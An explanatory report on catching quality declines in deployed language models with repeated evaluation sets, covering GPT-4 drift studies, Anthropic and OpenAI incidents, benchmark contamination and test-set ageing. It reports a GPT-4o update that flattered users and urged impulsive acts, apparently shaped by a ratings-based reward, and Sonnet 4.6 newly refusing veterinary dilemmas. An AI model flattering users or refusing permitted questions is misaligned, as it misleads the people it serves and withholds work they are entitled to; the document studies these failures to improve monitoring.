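In a few published incidents, someone later worked out what had changed in a model and compared it with the test results. The tests were researchers' questions to two dated versions of a model, a company's checks before a release, and a set of moral dilemmas that one researcher ran twice. None was a sentinel set that a team had run for months, but a sentinel set can fail in all the same ways.

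### A score that depended on the choice of numbers

The best-known case dates from July 2023, when Chen and colleagues published the first version of their comparison. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money, and these results seemed to confirm it.

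All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that none of the four versions could test whether a number was prime, and that only their usual guess had changed.

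Chen and colleagues later revised the paper to use 500 primes and 500 composites. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June score is about what a model gets by answering "composite" nearly every time.

The March figure is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84% on the balanced set, the same as GPT-4 did in March. The score alone can't show whether GPT-4 worked this way, and researchers who read its answers disagreed about its reasoning. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning for eight numbers and found mostly sound logic, some arithmetic slips and seven correct conclusions.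 Narayanan and Kapoor were more critical of such answers, because the model listed the divisors it needed to try and then gave the result without doing the divisions.

The drop in answer length between the versions is not in dispute. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. The revised paper adds a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on both tasks, with and without the request to reason.

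| Task | Request to reason step by step | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | No | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Prime or composite | Yes | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | No | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | Yes | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the request for written reasoning, the June version did somewhat worse on primes and slightly better on happy numbers. Most of the decline appeared only with the request, which the June version ignored. The drop from 97.6% to 2.4% therefore combined a real change, the loss of written reasoning, with a flaw in the choice of questions. If every question has the same correct answer, the score mainly measures how often the model gives that answer.

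### Behavior, capability and broken applications

Chen and colleagues also gave both versions 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted code against hidden tests. The site accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. The June version had surrounded its code with formatting marks that make a chat window display it neatly. LeetCode treated these marks as part of the program and rejected the code.

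Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper never checked whether the code was correct. The revised version checked this after removing everything that wasn't code, and found that GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. That is nine more problems out of 50, which could be chance, but it is no sign of a collapse.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the result by separating capability from behavior. A model has a capability if some prompt can bring it out, while its behavior is how it responds to a particular prompt. Chatbots get their capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive for a developer to repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens regularly, then shapes their behavior. A model's behavior should therefore vary much more than its capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence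 that GPT-4 had lost any capabilities.

A change in behavior can still break an application. Someone who read GPT-4's code in a chat window in June got a tidier answer that was at least as likely to work, but a company whose program passed the answer straight to a Python interpreter got an error nine times out of ten, even though its prompt had asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers work hard to find prompts that work, and that being able to restore the old result with a different prompt is little comfort to them. Willison (2023), a software developer who also doubted that GPT-4 had declined, suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

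Formatting can also raise a score. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one March example, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but LangChain could not read it because it wasn't in the required format. Some of the increase therefore came from better formatting rather than greater knowledge.

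The largest change was on a test that asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets. GPT-4 followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets, but it capitalized the first letter of the answer. This matters only if the program that reads the answer is case-sensitive.

A formatting change is part of a deployed system's condition whenever another program reads the answers, but it is a mistake to treat a formatting failure as a loss of skill. A team can distinguish the two by scoring each answer twice, once as it arrives and once after a script has removed the formatting. If only the first score falls, the team needs to repair its prompt or parser. If both fall, the answers themselves have probably got worse.

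### Serving faults that evaluations did not register

In the summer of 2025, users of Anthropic's models got worse answers while the company's evaluations showed no decline. Willison (2025) quotes the dates from Anthropic's status page. One bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more requests affected from August 29. Another affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Opus 3 as affected too. In the log, Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the root causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

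At the time, Anthropic relied mainly on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics to check its systems. Engineers also made spot checks and released each change to a small group first. The company says these evaluations didn't capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Many evaluations score only the final result, so a fault can go undetected if the model corrects it along the way. Suppose a model writes a stray Thai character into a program, notices the error message and corrects the line. The finished program passes its tests, so the session gets the same score as one without the error. But the user has waited longer, paid for more tokens and seen the model make a strange mistake.

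At first, the routing bug affected too few requests for a set of a few hundred items to detect. The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an engineer who reran a user's example and got a good answer had little evidence that the fault was absent.

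To fix this bug, Anthropic replaced an approximate method of finding the most likely next tokens with an exact one. It also moved some calculations to more precise numbers and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, the servers that real users reach. This is close to running a sentinel set, and it could catch faults that tests before release cannot detect because they begin later or affect only some servers. A sentinel set would have to cover all three hardware platforms that the service runs on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that developers discussing the incident pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three platforms.

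### Three changes to Claude Code

Three changes made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, and they got past Anthropic's checks in different ways. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Medium effort scored slightly lower on Anthropic's evaluations but responded much faster on most tasks, and the company considered this a good trade. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default. After about five weeks, the company reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

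In this case the tests correctly showed a decline, but the company misjudged how much it would matter. A slightly lower average can mean slightly worse results on every task, or no loss on easy tasks and a serious one on hard tasks. In its account, Anthropic does not specify which happened. People who use a programming assistant for difficult work would notice a serious loss on hard tasks much more than the average suggests. Separate scores for easy and hard tasks would have given the company a better basis for its decision.

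The memory fault went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how an internal version handled queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when testing a build meant for the public. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

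The fault probably did raise another measurement, the number of tokens processed per session. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing text that the server has already processed. The fault kept deleting part of that text, so the server had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too soon. The operator might therefore have noticed the fault in a chart of tokens per session before it showed up in any measure of quality. Keeping such a chart takes little effort because the operator already records the numbers for billing.

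The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, 100 words in final answers. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16 with a new model, Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the length limits.

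Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran, how many items they contained or how much their scores vary by chance. If a team runs many evaluations and reports the one whose score fell, the drop will tend to look larger than it is. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop. By the sizing formula for paired comparisons, a set needs at least about 500 items to reliably detect a three-point drop like this one. The original evaluations may therefore have been too small to show it, even if they tested the right skills.

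Users of Opus 4.7 got the new model and the new prompt line on the same day, so there was no earlier period of normal use to compare with. A team that changes the model and the prompt together can separate their effects only by testing the combinations, as Anthropic did afterwards.

Anthropic then began running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and it continues to remove individual lines to measure their effects. Any change that might reduce quality for another goal now gets a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. The company also said that more of its staff would use exactly the same build as the public. This last measure addresses the most basic problem, which is that tests of an internal build measure a different system from the one users have. The published list of changes does not mention a test that leaves sessions idle.

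### An update that users liked in a trial

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that had done well in evaluations and in a trial with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the release began on April 24. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

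The standard evaluations had looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the scores and the user trial. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

Part of the failure was a gap in coverage, which new test items could fill. A deeper problem with the trial was that people often like being flattered. OpenAI suspects its training had the same weakness, because the update used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That reward may have weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

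This matters for any team that validates a sentinel set against outcomes in real use. If the team evaluating the update had used immediate ratings as the outcome, both the set and the ratings would have shown an improvement. A better outcome would have been an expert's judgment of whether the advice served the user, or the user's own opinion some weeks later. The testers' unease is also similar to the case of micro1's unreleased interviewing agent, where a reviewer's overall impression became much worse while the technical scores hardly changed.

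OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behavior problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the evidence came from people's judgment and the metrics looked good.

### Changes behind a fixed name

A version name is a proxy when a team takes it as evidence that nothing has changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a pinned version, but Anthropic says the systems around the weights can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects each token. Anthropic expects these changes to cause only minor differences.

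Huang's July 2026 paper *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which he later extended, examines how the form of a question affects a model's answers to moral dilemmas. One measure is how much an answer depends on which option comes first. Another compares answers to "do you approve?" with answers to "do you oppose?", which should be opposites. Both run from −1 to 1, and zero means that the form makes no difference. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers to matched questions in June and August 2026, using 768 trials in total.

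| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of "approve" or "oppose", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Share of answers with reasoning, low effort | 59% | 0% |

The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine that it had answered in June.

The halving of the order effect is the least certain of these results because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions. Two larger comparisons gave reductions of between 41% and 48%, so it is fairly certain that the effect shrank, though not by exactly how much. For comparison, Huang also sent identical prompts to two other Claude models on two occasions, two to four weeks apart. The models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and their average position on the dilemmas moved by no more than 0.007. On GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model,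 only 85.6% of answers matched, yet the average moved by just 0.001, so a model can change many individual answers between runs while its average barely moves.

Huang sent both sets of questions to Sonnet 4.6 through the same command-line program. The text this program adds to each request differed only in dates and version numbers, so it is an unlikely cause. He could not identify which part of Anthropic's service had changed and found no announcement of a change.

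A single summary score would have hidden much of this. The average size of the two effects fell from about 0.22 to 0.18, less than a fifth, even though one of them had halved. The new refusals could go uncounted, because many scoring scripts drop unanswered questions and average the rest. A set's script should count refusals separately for the same reason it should count unfinished answers.

Nobody measured what these changes meant for users. Less dependence on the order of options is probably an improvement. But an operator who had chosen low effort because it still gave some reasoning got a different product, and a veterinary service might have seen new refusals. Huang recommends that anyone combining results from different dates first repeat some of the earlier questions and report how much the answers have changed.

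When Kirgis and colleagues retested ChatGPT-5, they found that its behavior had flipped between harmful and helpful, though its name had also stayed the same. They tested on only two dates, so their results cannot show whether the behavior changed in one step or gradually, or whether the second result lasted.

### Sorting the cases by cause

Several of the cases had more than one cause, and each cause calls for a different repair.

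| What failed | Cases | What could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of items | GPT-4 and prime numbers; the GPT-4o update; the memory fault in Claude Code | Equal numbers of primes and composites; items that invite flattery; sessions resumed after an hour |
| The scoring | GPT-4 and runnable code; the serving faults of 2025 | Separate scores for format and content; a count of errors made along the way |
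| The system under test | The serving faults; the memory fault | Repeated runs on every production route; tests of the public build |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Probably the length limit in Claude Code | More items, or more runs of each |
| The decision based on the results | Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code; the GPT-4o update | Separate results for hard tasks; more weight on testers' judgment |
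| Trust in a version name | Claude Sonnet 4.6; ChatGPT-5 | The same questions, repeated on later dates |

More items or more runs would have helped with few of these failures. Running a test of 500 primes ten times, for example, would only have made the misleading score more precise.

These cases can't be used to calculate how often tests miss a decline, because that would require a count of all declines, including those that nobody noticed and those that tests caught before release, which companies rarely publish. Most public incidents drew many complaints and happened at a company willing to explain them. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it published two detailed reports, so its number of cases is not evidence that its services fail more often than others. The table also underrepresents the causes of faults that users don't notice, since those faults rarely become published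 cases.

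## How a reused set ages and how it is replaced

Unlike a laboratory control sample, a sentinel set is not used up by testing, so the thousandth run is as useful as the first if nobody acts on the scores. A set ages when knowledge of its items or scores influences the system. For example, engineers may tune the prompt until the score rises, or a provider may train its next model on the questions. A set also ages when the world changes, so that a stored answer is no longer correct or users no longer ask such questions.

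### Tuning the system to the set

Suppose an engineer tries 20 edits to the system prompt, runs the sentinel set after each one, and keeps every edit that raised the score. Some of these edits also help users, but others only happen to suit the set's 200 questions, so the score improves more than users' results do. If the provider then releases a model on which those other edits no longer work, the score falls, and the team investigates a decline that no user has noticed.

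Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because each new attempt depends on how earlier attempts scored on the same data. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) attack the leaderboard of a prediction competition to show how much damage such reuse can do. Their attack also works on a set of 200 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows none of the answers fills in many answer sheets at random, has each one scored, and keeps the sheets with at least half the answers right. They then fill in a final sheet, answering each question by a majority vote of the kept sheets.

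| Random sheets scored | Expected score of the best single sheet | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 61% |
| 200 | 60% | 71% |
| 800 | 61% | 86% |

On new questions, both methods would get 50%. Picking the best of k sheets benefits from the luck of only one sheet, so the error grows very slowly, roughly as √(log k / n) for n questions. The majority vote uses the earlier scores to decide which sheets to keep. Each kept sheet matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the error at first grows roughly as √(k/n).

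Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random label for each row. They looked for columns that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a holdout set (data set aside for testing). They built a classifier from the 500 strongest of these columns and tested it on the same holdout set of 10,000 rows. It scored over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

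Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set. If the training score is close to the holdout score, the analyst gets only a confirmation. Otherwise the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added. In the same experiment, this prevented the false result. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter scheme that releases only yes-or-no answers.

Short answers help because they limit how many ways a developer's choices can depend on the set. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the answers so far could have formed N different sequences, the chance that the set misleads the developer is at most N times what it would be with fresh data. Twelve monthly scores out of 200 can form more than 10²⁷ sequences. Twelve reports of "alarm" or "no alarm" can form 4,096, or only 13 if at most one is an alarm.

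Blum and Hardt propose a rule for competitions, called the Ladder, that publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. A sentinel set can't use this rule unchanged, because the Ladder repeats the old best score whenever a new one is lower, which would hide every decline. A team can get much of the benefit by showing the scores only to the people who monitor the system. The engineers who change prompts work on a separate development set and learn only whether the sentinel set has triggered an alarm. They will usually need to read the failed items to fix a fault, and the team should then move those items to the development set and replace them with new ones.

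### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

The attack is a worst case. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries to a real competition on photo quality and found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and labelling instructions. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but their ranking hardly changed.

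Models that scored higher on the old sets tended to lose less on the new ones. A gain of one point on the old set went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. This suggests that tuning to the old images didn't cause the drops, since later models should then have lost the most, because their developers had the most past scores to learn from. Chance couldn't explain drops this large either, since 10,000 new images give a margin of about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

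A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the replication of ImageNet had introduced a statistical bias. The replication's makers had tried to match old and new images on a measure of quality based on human judgments. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the images' quality and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

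These results are reassuring for anyone who wants to know which model is best, because the ranking stays largely the same when every model's score drops by a similar amount. They don't help a team that tracks one system, because its conclusions depend on the level of the score. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet images and 67.0% on the new ones with the same weights. A team that had switched sets between two nights would have recorded an 11.3-point drop even though the model hadn't changed.

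Scores can also inflate enough to spoil a sentinel set while the ranking of models stays stable. If tuning adds three points to an assistant's score, its rank among models that are ten points apart doesn't change, but the gain could cancel a real three-point decline in the team's own record. The image studies are weak evidence about language models, whose training data may contain the test questions and their answers.

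### When the questions enter the training data

SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen to a public set. It consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, a model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed those with obvious problems. It became a standard measure for new models.

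On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, leaked items and faulty tests. To look for leaks, the company used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. The Google model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

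The hidden tests sometimes required details that the task description left out. In one case, a solution had to use a parameter with a particular name. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that such a parameter existed. A programmer who didn't know about it could have written a working fix and still failed the tests.

To measure how common such faults were, the company audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole set. Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking organization, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed.

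The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict and unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training. The announcement doesn't give the number of points each model gained from this exposure, so nobody can correct old scores for it.

A leak can affect scores on a sentinel set only when the model's weights change, because a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from the questions it answers. The score then rises on the day of an update, when the team most needs an accurate reading. A team can check for this by scoring public and private items separately. If an update raises the public score much more than the private score, a leak is a likely cause.

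Private items can leak too. A team that rents its model sends the questions to the provider on every run, so it should check whether the contract allows the provider to train on them. It should also keep the answers on its own machines. For items that must be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find the items and remove them from training data.

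### Answers that go out of date

Some items' expected answers go out of date, for example when a shop shortens its refund period. If six of 200 questions depend on that period, the score falls by three points once someone updates the assistant, because its correct answers no longer match the expected ones.

Each item should carry the date and source of its answer, and the team should recheck answers that depend on prices, laws, software versions or company policy more often than answers about arithmetic. When an answer changes, the team should treat the corrected question as a new item. If the team only edits the answer, the chart will show a jump on that date. If it also rescores old responses with the new answer, the assistant will look wrong in periods when it was right.

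### When users change and the set does not

A set can become less relevant as users' requests change, even if all its answers remain correct and secret. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) examined WildChat, a public collection of about a million requests to OpenAI models. They divided the English requests from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods and compared earlier and later periods using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.54, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the whole collection. In a small sample that they read, later requests tended to be longer and to contain more instructions about format.

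To see whether this mattered, they trained small models on requests from one period, user group or place and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle", a model trained on requests like those in the test, and judged which were better.

| What differed between training and test | Average similarity | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
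| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The overall loss rate of 73% is a share of head-to-head comparisons, not a drop in accuracy. It shows that training on matching requests would have worked better, but not that a model answered new requests worse than old ones. The effect of time was fairly small, though it tended to grow with the interval.

The test design may explain part of the contrast between the rows. In the tests over time, the oracle's training data included the earlier periods, so the two models had learned from similar material. In the tests by user group, many heavy users sent near-copies of the same request, and an oracle may have trained on requests that closely resembled those in the test. The models also had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the requests are now more than two years old. Still, the user groups differed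 less than the time periods did but had twice the loss rate, so the size of a shift is a poor predictor of the harm it does.

To keep a set relevant, a team has to know what users ask, and privacy rules may forbid it to read their requests. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a system called ProxyDrift that Microsoft uses in software with hundreds of millions of users. Inside the protected environment, the system labels each request on 21 dimensions. A language model assigns 17 of the labels, such as the user's intent, the subject, the formality and the length of document wanted. Ordinary software works out the other four, such as the request's length and language, directly. Only the labels leave that environment. The system then compares how often each label occurs in live traffic and in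 the evaluation set:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two) / (average distance after shuffling the set's shares)

Shuffling assigns the set's percentages to random labels to estimate the distance expected by chance. If the actual distance is 0.2 and the average shuffled distance is 0.5, the alignment is 0.6. A perfect match scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores 0. The overall score averages the dimensions, giving less weight to those that overlap.

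Over the years, staff had written a test set by hand for a tool that creates Excel files, and its alignment score was 0.284. Levit and colleagues then generated about 1,000 artificial sets of labels that matched a week of traffic in April 2026. Their generator preserved links between labels, so it would rarely pair a legal document with a casual tone. The new set scored 0.917, which was expected because they had built it from the same statistics that the alignment score measures.

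The tool did worse on the realigned questions than on the old set. On a five-point scale, a model judge's average score fell from 4.29 to 3.71 for accuracy and from 3.85 to 3.44 for reliability. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had overstated the tool's performance. That is plausible, but artificial questions can be harder or easier than real ones with the same labels. Either way, a team that had switched sets abruptly and charted only the score would have reported a serious decline.

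Sometimes a team can adjust the weights instead of replacing items. Suppose the assistant gets 90% on billing questions and 80% on everything else, and billing grows from a quarter of requests to half. Updating the weights to match raises the overall score from 82.5% to 85%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Recalculating earlier scores with the new weights removes this false improvement. Reweighting can't help with a subject the set doesn't cover.

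### Replacing items step by step

1. When the team first builds the set, it collects twice as many items as it needs and divides them at random into an active set and a reserve. Engineers don't see the reserve or its detailed results.
2. A few times a year, the team runs both. If the active set's score has risen by more than the reserve's, the system has probably become tuned to the active items.
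3. The team retires items by a rule it wrote down in advance. It might retire any item that has leaked, has an outdated answer, has guided an engineer's work, or has produced the same result for six months.
4. Before retiring any items, the team runs them alongside their replacements on the same system for several nights.
5. It uses those nights to link the old scale to the new one, and records the correction and its uncertainty.

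The reserve check needs repeated runs. If each half has 200 items and chance changes 6% of results between runs, running each half once at the start and once later can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.9 points or more. Running each half five times at both points lowers this threshold to about 3.1 points. The extra runs don't age the reserve as long as the results don't influence engineers' decisions and the provider doesn't train on the questions.

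The team needs the written rule because people tend to look for faults in the questions a system fails. Suppose the assistant passes 170 of 200 questions, and the team reviews the 30 failures and removes ten as unfair. The score rises from 85% to 89.5% with no change in the assistant. If the team also reviewed a random sample of passed questions, it would find some where wrong answers are marked correct.

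### Linking the old and new scales

Suppose the team replaces 50 of its 200 items. The assistant passes 45 of the 50 retired items, many of which have become easy, and 35 of the 50 new ones. It still passes 125 of the 150 remaining items.

| | Remaining 150 items | Other 50 items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 125 | 45 (retired) | 170, or 85% |
| New set | 125 | 35 (new) | 160, or 80% |

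Without linking, the replacement looks like a drop of five points and sets off an alarm on a chart whose lower limit is about 163. If the team runs all 250 items on the same nights, it finds that the new set is harder for this assistant, which answers ten fewer questions correctly. The team then adds ten to each new score or starts a new chart at 160. If the score is 156 a month later, the linked score is 166, so the assistant has lost about four questions since the old period, not the 14 it would appear to have lost from the raw scores.

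The correction is also subject to error. If the assistant has a 50% chance of correctly answering each of five of the retired items and five of the new ones, a correction estimated from five nights of overlap has a standard deviation of about 0.7 questions. Later runs can't reduce this error, because it affects all of them equally. After four such replacements, the corrections alone give a comparison with the original set a standard deviation of 1.4 questions, or 0.7 points.

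Adding a constant also assumes that both sets respond equally when the system changes. The CIFAR-10 results show that this can be wrong. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted is

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A fall from 95% to 93% on the old images corresponds to a fall from 87.9% to 84.5% on the new ones. Correcting the new scores by a constant would therefore make a two-point decline look like one of 3.4 points. The line relating the two sets describes differences between many models, so a single system could follow a different one. A team can estimate the slope for its own system by running both sets on a normal copy and on a copy with a planted fault. If the fault lowers the score by 8 points on the old set and 12 on the new one, the slope for that kind of fault is 1.5.

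Changing the test software requires as much care as changing the items. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose considerably. It was able to retest key models because they were still available, and by default it displays only results from the new version. A team can't retest last month's version of a rented system, so it has to run the old and new test setups side by side before the old one is gone.

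### When the shared items have drifted

If the provider replaces the model in the same week that the team replaces its items, there may be no time for an overlap. The team then has to rely on the 150 items that both sets share. If the assistant does as well on them as before, the team will infer that the assistant hasn't changed and that any remaining difference comes from the new items.

This inference fails if the shared items have leaked. Suppose the new model is six points worse on real requests, but its training data contained the shared items. It would pass 116 of them without this exposure, but its memory of the answers brings this back up to 125. It also passes 32 of the 50 new items, where the old model would have passed 35, for a total of 157. Since the shared items show no change, the team decides that the new set is 13 questions harder than the old one and adds 13 to the score.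 The linked score is 170, the same as before, so the team misses a decline worth 12 questions.

Even the right correction of ten would give 167, within the chart's limits. Charting the shared and new items separately would give the team a better chance, because the new items would stay about three questions below the overlap figure, but without an overlap the team has no such figure.

Outdated reference answers cause the opposite error. If the assistant starts giving the new refund period while the shared items are still marked against the old one, the team will wrongly conclude that the assistant has become worse and will underestimate how hard the new items are.

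Checking the shared items one by one can help. If scores on most of them hold steady and scores on a few rise or fall together, the team should examine those few and may leave them out of the link. This doesn't work if all the shared items leaked at once, because there are no unaffected items to compare them with. The team could still use reserve items that never left its control, if it ran them on the old model.

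The team can also link the two sets by running both on the stored open-weight model it keeps as an unchanged reference, even after the old system has gone. But a new set may be harder for one model than for another. Among the seven CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues summarize, the drop in accuracy on the new images ranged from 2.9 points for the best model to 12.5 for the weakest. Using the weakest model to link the scales would have overcorrected the best model's score by almost ten points, so the reference model should be about as capable on these items as the system it stands in for.
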